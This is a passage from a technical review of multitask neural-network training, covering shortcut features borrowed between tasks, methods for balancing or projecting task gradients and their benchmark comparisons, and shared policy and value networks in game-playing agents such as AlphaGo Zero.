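The first term is positive if the blurred shape looks high, and the second is positive if the right digit is high. The second term is larger in magnitude, so whenever the terms have opposite signs, the prediction matches the right digit instead of the blurred one it is supposed to be based on. If the labels agreed only half the time, the second term would be log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and the right digit would have no influence.

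| Accuracy on the left digit | Training (labels agree 80%) | Use (labels agree 50%) | Reversed (labels agree 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads only the left digit | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Head that reads both digits | 96% | 90% | 84% |

The head with the shortcut scores two percentage points higher in training but four lower in use. A designer who tested the network on more images like the training ones would choose it.

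Limited data can produce a weaker version of the same fault. Among 100 images whose two labels are unrelated, the number on which the labels agree typically differs from 50 by about five. If they agree on 55, the estimated weight for the irrelevant digit is log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. With 10,000 images, a typical weight is about 0.02.

This arithmetic does not depend on a shared trunk. A single-task network also sees the whole image, so the best predictor on its training data would use the right digit too. The claim that multitask networks are more prone to the fault therefore depends on how easily each network learns the irrelevant feature. A network trained only to read left digits gets a weak, indirect signal about right digits and may never learn to read them. A multitask trunk learns to read them because another task trains it to. This explanation is plausible, but it needs to be tested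 by experiment.

### Equal in training, worse on new images

Hu and colleagues compared single-task and multitask networks on two synthetic datasets. Multi-SEM consists of numbers generated from equations, so the researchers know which inputs belong to which label. Multi-MNIST consists of the two-digit images, where the digit on the other side is irrelevant by construction. For each network, they measured accuracy on training and held-out data, and the share of the output's sensitivity that was to irrelevant features. That share would be near zero for a network that uses only its own digit.

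On both datasets, the two kinds of network fitted the training data about equally well. The multitask network was less accurate on held-out data, and a larger share of its sensitivity was to features that belonged to the other task.

The equal training accuracy counts against another common explanation for negative transfer, that conflicting gradients prevent the network from fitting its tasks, because such a failure would have lowered training accuracy too. This network did reduce its training losses, so the problem was in the solution it found. Held-out accuracy alone would not show what was wrong with that solution, since ordinary overfitting also produces a gap between training and test accuracy. The sensitivity measurement links the gap to the other task's features, although it does not prove that they caused all of it.

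The digit test is harsh because the researchers split the images so that no pair of digits appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a 7 on the right appears in training only with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 on the left. A head that learns this will favor those five digits for the left position whenever the right digit is a 7, but in the test set the left digit is never one of them. Any use of one digit to predict the other is therefore misleading, as in the last column of the table above. The experiment is good evidence that the fault exists, but little evidence of how much harm to expect from an ordinary change of conditions.

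### A repair that chooses which features each task may use

The proposed fix replaces the single shared trunk with several modules and adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages them from duplicating each other's features. If one module mixed cow shapes with pasture, the cow classifier could not use the shapes without also taking in the pasture. Each task also learns weights that set how much it uses each module, and a second penalty limits how many modules each task uses. The design resembles a mixture of experts, except that the weights depend only on the task and not on the image.

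Sparse routes can still include shortcuts, because the pasture module may be one of the most useful in the training data. The last part of the repair therefore uses environments, which are groups of examples collected under different conditions, such as photographs from farms and from zoos. A route from the pasture module helps the cow task on the farms but hurts it in the zoos, while a route from a module for body shape helps in both. The objective penalises routes that do not help in every environment, so training weakens the pasture route and keeps the body-shape route.

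On five benchmarks (the two-digit images, film ratings and three sets of indoor or street scenes), the repair improved on ordinary multitask training by 5.5% on average. Without the environment-based penalty, the gain was still 3.0%. More than half of the full gain therefore came from separate modules and sparse routing, which could help for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Ordinary multitask training beat single-task training on three of the five benchmarks, so in those cases the benefits of sharing outweighed any harm from borrowed features.

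The repair can detect only a correlation that varies among the training environments. If every photograph of a cow comes from a farm, relying on the pasture helps in every environment, and the penalty does not discourage it. Chai, Lu and Wang (2025) make a related criticism in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*. They argue that most existing repairs, which aim for steady performance across unknown changes in the data, lack theoretical guarantees and can be sensitive to how researchers construct those changes.

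Their alternative looks for misleading tasks directly. It resamples the training data class by class and measures how much the correlation between two tasks' labels changes. If this flags one task as a likely source of shortcuts for another, further training discourages the second task's head from using information about the first. Only the heads change, so the method adds 13% to training time, compared with 45% for the modular repair.

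Chai and colleagues also compared multitask networks with single-task ones on street scenes. One task labels each pixel by object type and the other estimates distance. Foreground objects tend to be close to the camera in the training images but are spread evenly over distances in the test images. Compared with an ordinary multitask network, separate networks did 2.1% better at labeling and 2.6% better at distance. The modular repair gained 4.2% and 2.3%, and their own method gained 6.4% and 5.2%. Ordinary sharing therefore did slightly worse than separate networks when the correlation changed, but the best repaired shared network did better than separate ones on both tasks.

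### Chest X-rays with the correlation reversed

The closest recent test of the mechanism uses medical images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on two tasks at once, with a shared encoder (a trunk). On chest X-rays, the main task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the other was to identify the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that the two labels matched in 95% of them, so most patients with effusion were of one sex and most without it were of the other. They then tested the networks on ordinary images, images with no correlation between the labels, and images with the correlation reversed.

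On ordinary test images, the unrepaired network had an AUROC of 79 out of 100 for effusion. On the reversed images it scored 46, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, where the second task was telling thick strokes from thin ones, the score fell only from 96 to 88. The AUROC for drusen, small deposits that doctors look for in eye scans, fell from 99 to 74 when the misleading feature was an artificial image distortion.

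The encoder in these networks produced four numbers, two for each task, and each head received only its own pair. From the two effusion numbers, a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex with 85% accuracy but effusion with only 68%. The encoder had put information about sex into the effusion numbers because that lowered the effusion loss. Giving each task separate features does not prevent a shortcut if the layers beneath them are still shared and the objective does not discourage it.

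The simplest repair was rebalancing, or showing the network the rare combinations of labels more often. It raised the reversed score on the X-rays from 46 to 84. Adding a penalty on statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers raised the score to 85, a gain well within the variation between runs, and the penalty without rebalancing gave only 49. Another dependence penalty, based on mutual information, reached 85 without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes, compared with two minutes for rebalancing. On the eye scans, adding the first penalty to rebalancing helped more, raising the score from 90 to 98.

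Rebalancing requires labels for the misleading feature, which a multitask dataset often has already because the feature belongs to another task. A designer can therefore count how often the two tasks' labels occur together before training. This is much harder when nobody has labeled the shortcut.

The shortcut's effect depends on the strength of the correlation. For the digits, repairs made little difference until the labels matched in more than 85% of training images, but at 98% the best of them added 25 to 30 points on the reversed test. On the X-rays, several repairs began to help somewhere between 70% and 85%. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% as realistic, citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source.

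They did not train a network on effusion alone, so their results cannot show how much of the fall came from adding the second task. A single-task network trained on the same images might also have learned to recognise sex.

### Where sharing helps against shortcuts

*ORCA* (2025) finds the same problem in recommendation systems, where it attributes poor predictions of how long people will view an item to over-reliance on the signal for whether they will click on it. Its repair gives more weight to examples where the click prediction is accurate and the viewing-time prediction is not. *MIMM-X* (2025) builds on a repair for medical images that separates features from one known misleading factor, and extends it to several factors.

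In *CORE-MTL*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting the balance between tasks' gradients cannot remove shortcuts. In a simplified linear model, they prove that if the shared features mix stable content with changeable background, some change of conditions causes an error that no reweighting can eliminate. Their network separates the content of a scene from its lighting, texture and background, and passes only the content to the heads. After training on images from a video game, it estimated distances in real streets with an average error 27% below that of ordinary multitask training. But this would not fix the cow example, because once scenery is a task, pasture counts as content and is passed to the cow head.

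Extra tasks can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study On Robustness To Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that language models resist shortcuts mainly by learning from the few training examples in which the shortcut fails. When such examples were very scarce, training with the right auxiliary tasks significantly improved performance on difficult tests. However, adding a task that is free of the shortcut isn't enough. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), the network still learned the shortcut for its main task, even though researchers had added such a task hoping to teach it medically relevant features that the main task could use.

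There is strong evidence that a shared network can misuse one task's features for another when their labels are closely correlated and the correlation then changes. The evidence that sharing makes this worse than separate training is weaker, and comes mostly from synthetic data and deliberately altered benchmarks. Removing the borrowed features can also lower accuracy when conditions stay the same. In the invented digit example, a head that ignored the right digit would lose two points as long as the labels still agreed 80% of the time. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* describes a method with an adjustable setting for how much of the link between tasks to remove, because removing it can raise accuracy on changed data but lower it on familiar data.

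## Scene-understanding networks and the problem of conflicting gradients

A household robot or a self-driving car has to work out several things from one camera image: how far away each point is, which way each surface faces, and what kind of object each pixel belongs to. Engineers often use one trunk with a head for each task to save computing time. In the two-digit experiment, such a network fitted its training data as well as separate networks did, and its problems came from borrowed features. Many researchers who study scene understanding instead think that conflicting gradients keep a shared network from learning its tasks well. They propose either keeping the conflicting tasks apart or changing how training combines them.

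### Which tasks to train together

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020) took the first approach in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* They used Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor photographs with labels for 26 tasks, and studied the tasks in sets of five, such as labeling objects, estimating depth, estimating surface direction, and finding edges and keypoints. Five tasks form 31 possible groups, from each task alone to all five together. They compared performance on each task across different groups, then looked for the set of networks that covered all five tasks with the lowest total loss within a fixed computing budget. A few networks with well-matched tasks could beat both a single network for all five and a separate network for each.

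One task often helped another without being helped in return. Training a network to predict surface direction tended to improve its results on other tasks, but its surface direction results tended to get worse. Adding surface direction might therefore help a designer who mainly wants to predict depth, while one who mainly wants surface direction might do better to train it alone. The pattern also changed with the size of the network and the amount of data, so tasks that are compatible in one project may not be in another.

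Trying every group soon becomes too expensive, since ten tasks form 1,023 groups. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, trained all the tasks together once and measured their effects on one another along the way. At intervals they took a trial step on the shared weights for task i alone and checked what it did to task j:

affinity of i for j = 1 − (loss of j after the step) / (loss of j before the step)

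A positive value means that the step for task i also helped task j. The measure can differ in the two directions, as the earlier example with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 2) shows. The dot product is −2, so with a step size of 0.01, a step for either task raises the other's loss by about 0.02. If the main loss is 1.0 and the auxiliary loss is 0.2, the auxiliary task's affinity for the main task is about −0.02, and the main task's affinity for the auxiliary task is about −0.10. The second is five times as large because the same increase is measured against a smaller loss.

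Fifty and colleagues averaged these values over training and chose the groups with the highest totals. On Taskonomy, the test loss was 10.0% lower than with all the tasks in one network, and the method ran 11.6 times faster than an earlier grouping method. However, the values measure how one step changes a training loss, which may differ from the effect on new images.

The largest study of network size is by Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*. They trained networks on pairs of tasks using about 275,000 Taskonomy images, and compared each shared network with single-task networks of the same size, whose settings they had tuned first. Shared networks generally did better relative to single-task networks as size increased. They found the same trend on DomainNet, where the task is always to name the object and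 the images come in six styles. Training on photographs and sketches together hurt small networks and helped large ones. The benefits were again uneven across tasks. In one Taskonomy pair, several shared networks beat the single-task network at estimating depth, but none did so at labeling objects.

### Capacity as a cause of harm

If larger networks suffer less, some negative transfer may come from a lack of room in the trunk. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, turns this idea into a bound from information theory. Suppose the trunk can pass on at most C bits of information about each input. Then

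total information about all the labels, counted task by task ≤ C + redundancy

The redundancy is the sum of the labels' separate information contents minus their joint information content, so it measures how much the labels overlap. For example, if three yes/no tasks have evenly split labels, each label carries one bit. If the labels are unrelated, their joint content is three bits and the redundancy is zero. A trunk with a capacity of two bits can then supply at most two of the three bits, so at least one task won't get all the information it needs. If two of the labels always agree, the joint content is two bits and the redundancy is one. The bound on the total information supplied to the tasks then rises to three bits, because the same bit can serve two tasks. With unrelated tasks, the trunk's capacity has to grow in proportion to their number.

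Khan also derives a rule for when several smaller trunks, each for a group of tasks, do better than one trunk of the same total capacity. Splitting the tasks removes competition between unrelated ones but loses the overlap between labels in different groups, so it helps when the first effect is larger. In a simplified model with normally distributed data, the correlation between two labels has the same sign as the cosine between their gradients, provided the inputs are first rescaled to remove correlations among them. This gives some justification for grouping tasks by gradient similarity.

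The experiments used text, with a frozen language model and small trainable additions. Grouping 12 emotion labels by gradient similarity gave an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.708 when all the labels shared one addition of the same total size. But a capacity limit explains the results poorly, because a larger shared addition should then have helped. Instead, AUROC fell from 0.744 to 0.682 when Khan made the shared addition eight times as large, going from the smallest size tested to the largest. Results at the larger sizes also varied widely between runs, which suggests that unstable training did some of the harm. On eight more varied language tests, grouping gained only about 0.01. The bound is sound, but it is hard to apply to a scene network because nobody knows how many bits the trunk can carry.

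### Balancing the losses

Once tasks are grouped, researchers still have to decide how to train those that share a trunk. The simplest methods adjust the weight on each task's loss during training. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labeling objects is about ten times as large as the loss for depth, so if the two are simply added, the labeling gradient can easily outweigh the depth gradient.

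Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced uncertainty weighting in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2018). Each task has a trainable number σ, which stands for the amount of noise in its labels, and training lowers

L₁/(2σ₁²) + log σ₁ + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₂

Without the logarithms, training could lower the total by making both σ's very large. Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = L₁, so the weight of the first task settles at 1/(2L₁). A labeling loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and a depth loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 10. Both weighted losses then equal 0.5, whatever units the designers chose. The rule also makes a task's weight grow without limit as its training loss approaches zero, even if the network has merely memorised the examples.

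Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018) balanced the gradients' lengths in *GradNorm*. Their rule compares how far each loss has fallen since the start and gives a longer gradient to the task that is behind:

target length for task i = average length × (rᵢ)^α

Here rᵢ is the fraction of task i's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks, and α sets how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose one loss has fallen to 50% of its initial value and another to 25%. The average is 37.5%, so the r's are 1.33 and 0.67. With α = 1, the rule adjusts the task weights until the slower task's gradient is twice as long as the faster one's.

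Both rules treat the tasks as equally important, which suits a robot that needs all its outputs. A designer with one main task has no reason to want equal progress. GradNorm will give a slow-learning auxiliary task more influence over the shared weights, even if the task is slow because it is hard or badly labeled.

### Changing the direction of the step

Other methods look at the gradients' directions. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to large networks, searches for a step that lowers every loss. For two gradients g₁ and g₂, it picks the number a between 0 and 1 that makes the following mixture as short as possible, and steps against that mixture:

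a g₁ + (1 − a) g₂

With g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), the squared length of the mixture ag₁ + (1 − a)g₂ is 13a² − 14a + 5, which is smallest at a = 7/13. The mixture is then (0.62, 0.92). Its dot product with each gradient is 1.23, so both losses fall at the same rate.

PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. If g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, it replaces g₁ with

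g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

This is the part of g₁ at right angles to g₂. The rule then does the same to g₂, using the original g₁. In the example, the dot product is −2 and the squared lengths are 4 and 5. The first gradient becomes (2, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8), and the second becomes (−1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 2). Their sum is (1.6, 2.8), and a step against it lowers both losses.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Equivalent task weights | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
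|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 1 and 1 | −0.020 | −0.030 |
| MGDA | (0.62, 0.92) | 0.54 and 0.46 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| PCGrad | (1.6, 2.8) | 1.5 and 1.4 | −0.032 | −0.040 |

The plain sum lowers both losses too. PCGrad lowers them further mainly because its step is longer, and an engineer could get nearly the same result from the plain sum by raising the step size. This is because PCGrad's output, shown in the third column, is 1.5 times the first gradient plus 1.4 times the second, which is a weighted sum with slightly unequal weights. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always rescales the tasks' gradients in this way, and that with more than two tasks the weights are partly random because it applies its projections in random order.

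The rescaling matters more when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the auxiliary gradient is (−3, 6), the plain sum is (−1, 6), and the main loss rises. PCGrad produces (1.6, 6.8), equivalent to weighting the main gradient by 2.5 and the auxiliary gradient by 1.13, and the main loss falls. PCGrad corrects for the auxiliary task's large units automatically, but a designer could have made the same correction by hand.

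When two gradients point in opposite directions, such as (2, 0) and (−1, 0), both MGDA and PCGrad return zero and training stops. A step using the plain sum, (1, 0), would lower the main loss by 0.02 and raise the auxiliary loss by 0.01. That step would suit someone who cares only about the main task, but MGDA excludes any step that harms a task.

### Tests against a weighted sum

The papers that introduced these methods reported gains over adding up the losses. Kurin and colleagues retested several of them in one experimental pipeline against a plain sum with all task weights equal to 1. On two-digit images, the average accuracy over ten runs was 94.76% for the plain sum, 94.78% for MGDA and 94.79% for PCGrad. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes/no labels such as hair color, the plain sum scored 90.90%, PCGrad 90.93% and MGDA 90.22%. The highest score, 90.99%, came from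 drawing the task weights at random at every step. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA because it computed a separate gradient on all the shared weights for each of the 40 tasks. No method clearly won on Cityscapes or on the simulated robot-arm tasks of Meta-World either.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found gains because the special methods mostly act as regularisation, a general name for ways to reduce overfitting. When they removed the usual protections against overfitting from the CelebA network, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the other methods, but stopping it at the right time gave about the same accuracy. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly deletes entries of the gradients according to whether the tasks agree on their sign. A version that deleted entries regardless of sign did equally well, which is good evidence that, at least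 on CelebA, GradDrop did not work by resolving conflict. Without the protections, the plain sum also drove every task's training loss rapidly towards its minimum, which conflicting gradients should have prevented.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion but explained it differently. They trained small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, a pair they expected to interfere strongly. For the weighted sum, they trained 54 networks, using nine mixtures of the two languages with six step sizes each, and plotted the best French loss at each level of Chinese loss. The results of every special method fell on this curve. The methods' task weights hardly changed during most training runs, so they were in effect fixed weights that nobody had deliberately chosen.

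The choice of weights mattered most when one task had little data. French had 41 million training examples and Romanian had 610,000. Test results in both languages were best when about 70% of each batch was French and 30% was Romanian. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that these methods reduce overfitting, because the task required preventing overfitting on the scarce Romanian data.

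On Cityscapes, weighted sums gave the best test results on both tasks, and most of the best sums gave labeling a weight below 0.2. This seems to conflict with Kurin and colleagues' finding that equal weights were adequate. The way they selected results may partly explain the difference. They reported each measure from the point in training where it was best, so the depth and labeling scores could come from different versions of a network, which would make a trade-off between the tasks harder to see.

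Royer and colleagues measured gradient conflict directly. When they trained with equal task weights, conflicts often became more common towards the end, but the loss kept falling and the final network performed no worse. The share of conflicting gradients also depended heavily on the step size and much less on the network's width or depth, although network size strongly affected whether sharing helped. The number of conflicts is therefore a poor guide to harm, but it can still show which tasks are unlike the rest. On DomainNet, quick doodles conflicted most with the other image styles and were also the worst partner in joint training.

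Good task weights are hard to find because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Royer and colleagues trained 12 networks at once, regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, and randomly changed the copies' task weights. In a small network for all six DomainNet styles, the weights they found gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for PCGrad. The search used far more computation than PCGrad received, but equal weights also beat PCGrad and needed no search. PCGrad may have done poorly because it was designed for several tasks on the same images. On CelebA, with the 40 labels combined into eight tasks, the searched weights, equal weights and the best special methods all scored between 91.2% and 91.3%. The ranking of weights stayed much the same across network sizes, so an engineer can search with a small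 network and reuse the result in a large one.

### Trade-offs that no weighted sum can reach

Weighted sums are not always enough. The retests, as experiments, could not rule this out, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves it for networks with one shared layer, one head per task and no nonlinear functions. If the shared layer has at least as many features as there are tasks, every task can reach its best possible loss at once, with any positive weights. With fewer features, the tasks must compete, and some of the best compromises can be unreachable with any choice of weights.

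A small example shows how. Suppose three tasks share a single feature, and the ideal predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.4. Score each task by the fraction of its predictable variation that the feature captures. These are three of the possible features:

| Feature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Q | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

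R is the best choice if the goal is for the worst-served task to do as well as possible, and any feature that beats it on one task loses to it on another. But three-sevenths of P's scores plus four-sevenths of Q's gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.53, which is at least as good as R on every task. So whatever the weights, either P or Q has a higher weighted total than R, and R is never selected. Changing the weights makes training jump from one lopsided solution to another and skip the balanced one between them.

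Hu and colleagues show that, for networks with a single feature, weighted sums can reach every such compromise if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. The three tasks above don't meet it, because at least one pair remains negatively correlated whichever signs are flipped. If the ideal predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

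The researchers checked this on real data on the forces in a robot arm, with three tasks and one shared feature. They trained with 100,000 random sets of weights, and the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well while the rest did worse. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums reached. Its stopping rule may not help a designer who cares mainly about one task, but it proved useful for people who want all three predictions to be decent.

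This result may apply less to scene networks, whose trunks compute hundreds or thousands of features for a handful of tasks. That looks more like the case in which weighted sums suffice. The proof also covers only two kinds of crowded network, those with one shared feature and those with one feature fewer than there are tasks, and it assumes that all the tasks use the same inputs. Hu and colleagues object that the theory behind weighted sums assumes bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks do not have, so it does not explain the good results in practice. They say they do not mean to refute Xin and colleagues.

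There are cheap ways round the limitation. One is to keep two networks and choose between them at random for each input. Using P three-sevenths of the time and Q the rest gives the average scores of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.53, better than R, though any single input still gets a lopsided network. Another is to combine the losses differently. Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises only the largest weighted loss, and with equal weights it selects R in the example. Its drawback is that training can jerk back and forth as different tasks take turns at having the largest loss. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

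μ log( exp(α₁(L₁ − z₁)/μ) + exp(α₂(L₂ − z₂)/μ) + … )

Each z is slightly below the lowest value its loss could reach, and a smaller μ brings the formula closer to the true maximum. The gradient is again a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, but the weights shift automatically towards whichever task is furthest behind. Training needs only one gradient calculation per step, so it avoids most of the computation that MGDA and PCGrad require.

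### The position in 2026

New methods continue to appear, and most comparisons come from people proposing one. Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues (2026), in *CRLoMTL*, trained many rival methods on the same modern image network. On PASCAL-Context, the network labels objects and human body parts, finds the most eye-catching region and estimates surface direction. They report average gains over single-task training of 2.23% for a plain weighted sum, 2.22% for MGDA and 2.46% for PCGrad. The 2.23% figure seems to be an error, since the four scores given for the weighted sum average out to a gain of 2.44%, almost the same as PCGrad's. On NYUD-v2, a set of indoor scenes with two tasks, the weighted sum gained 3.92% and PCGrad 2.87%, while two newer methods gained slightly more than 4%.

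Their own method gained 2.77% and 5.03%. It trains small additions for each task separately, merges the directions that the tasks have in common, and leaves the original trunk frozen. Because it changes which weights the tasks share as well as how their gradients combine, its gains are weak evidence about whether projecting gradients works. On CelebA, four of the rival methods did worse than single-task training, one by 10.5%, although three of the four had gained between 1.5% and 4% on both other benchmarks.

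No method for resolving gradient conflict has reliably beaten a weighted sum of the task losses with well-chosen weights on the standard image benchmarks. The differences are usually a percentage point or two, and which approach does better varies by benchmark. The conflict-resolving methods are most likely to have an advantage when the shared layers are very small and the designers want every task to do reasonably well. When tasks do harm each other, a larger network, different weights or separate task groups are simpler and better first remedies.

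### Reading a multitask result

The disputes over these methods also show that judging whether training on several tasks helped or hurt first requires a single-task baseline of the same size, tuned with equal care. Agiza and colleagues report that the gain from a plain weighted sum rises to 5.66% on a larger network, but the individual scores reproduce that figure only if the larger network is compared with the smaller single-task networks. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing therefore comes from using a bigger network.

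Computing budgets matter for the same reason. In the translation experiments, MGDA cut the training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues used the same resources to train a network four times as deep with an ordinary weighted sum. It ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved results for both languages. A method that takes twice as long should have to beat a baseline given the same amount of time, whether that time is used to train a larger network or to search for better weights.

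Repeating each run with a few random seeds is necessary but may not be enough. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced step sizes, and the choice of those three caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the seed did. This may be why five earlier studies published errors for MGDA on CelebA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. In Xin and colleagues' own careful comparison, the weighted sum had an error of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%. Many papers also report scores on the same images used to choose settings. Doing this lowered the weighted sum's error from 9.23% to 8.73%, a bigger change than switching between any two of those methods made.

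Finally, the average should be reported with each task's score, because it can improve while one task gets worse. On PASCAL-Context, Agiza and colleagues tested 15 ways of training the four tasks together. All 15 improved on single-task training on average but were worse at labeling human body parts. The single-task network scored 61.9 out of 100 on that task, the weighted sum 60.2, and the best shared network 61.2. An engineer building a system to track people's hands near machinery would have done better to train a network on body-part labeling alone.

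## Game-playing agents that choose actions and predict results in one network

A program that learns to play a game usually chooses an action in each situation and predicts how the game will end from there. Its policy gives every possible action a probability, and its value estimate predicts a result such as the final score or the chance of winning. Both use the same board or screen as input, so researchers often give them one trunk with two heads. The value estimate also helps to decide what the policy learns, whereas the depth output in a scene-understanding network does not change the correct labels for objects.

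Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing the agent correct actions. Suppose an agent predicts a final score of 6, takes an action and ends with 8. The score is 2 points higher than predicted, and researchers call this difference the action's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the simplest shared design, training lowers a weighted sum of the policy loss and the value loss.

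### A shared trunk for Go

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network has a 39-layer trunk that feeds a two-layer policy head and a three-layer value head. The policy head assigns a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The value head produces a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

To choose a move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The policy head steers them towards promising moves, and the value head judges the positions they reach. This search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so training pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. It also pulls v towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The loss for one position is

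(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all moves a, and the last term discourages large weights. For example, suppose the value head outputs 0.2 and the player goes on to win. The first term is 0.8² = 0.64. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the policy head gives them 50% and 25%, the second term is 0.90. The policy and value losses are similar in size here, and AlphaGo Zero weights them equally.

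AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had separate policy and value networks. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the effect of combining them on a shared trunk. They trained shared and separate networks on the same two million games of self-play, using both AlphaGo Lee's type of layers and a newer type. Sharing slightly lowered accuracy at predicting human professionals' moves, but it reduced the error in predicting the winner and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games.

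The network that predicted moves more accurately was the weaker player. In another comparison, a network trained on human games also predicted professionals' moves more accurately than a self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught program played much better.

Silver and colleagues credit part of the gain to speed. Every player in these matches had five seconds per move, and a shared trunk saves computing time, so the programs with shared networks could examine more positions. They think it matters more that training on both tasks regularises the network, pushing it towards features with several uses. The lower error in predicting the winner supports this, because speed cannot affect that error. But the matches don't show how much of the 600-point gain came from each cause.

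### Levels that an agent can memorise

A Go program plays on the same board under the same rules in every game. Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar levels. Software generates the levels, which differ in layout, background and color. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new.

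Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shared trunk is harmful in this setting. They use the example of Ninja, a game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, one on a black background and one on blue. The best action is the same in both, but a trained agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. It receives a reward of 10 only at the end, and later rewards count for less. If each step reduces the reward's value by 0.1%, the opening of the black level has a value of 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 and the opening of the blue one has a value of 9.51.

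Nothing in the visible layout explains the difference, so the value head can lower its loss only by recognising the level, for instance from its background. A shared trunk passes this shortcut feature on to the policy head, as in the two-digit experiment. On a new level, the background can't be used to predict the length, and a policy that has come to depend on the background may choose badly.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorisation. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the goal approached, as they would if the agent had memorised how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern. Among agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors scored better on new levels. That correlation is weak evidence against sharing, because training on more levels makes values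 harder to memorise and could also improve the policy for other reasons.

### Training the two tasks at different times

Using two separate networks, the obvious remedy, failed in an earlier experiment. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested it on Procgen with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm. PPO learned far less with separate networks, even on the training levels. Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the policy's gradients, which are sparse and noisy when an agent learns from images. The value task gives the trunk a steadier signal.

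Cobbe and colleagues' own method, PPG, keeps that signal but limits when it can act. For 32 rounds, separate networks learn the policy and the value. Then an auxiliary phase trains an extra value head on the policy network, using the data from all 32 rounds, to lower

value error of the extra head + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and is zero if they haven't changed. The phase therefore improves the policy network's features while leaving its behavior nearly the same. The agent never uses the extra head's predictions. (A version with a single network, which blocks the value gradient from the trunk outside the auxiliary phase, did almost as well.)

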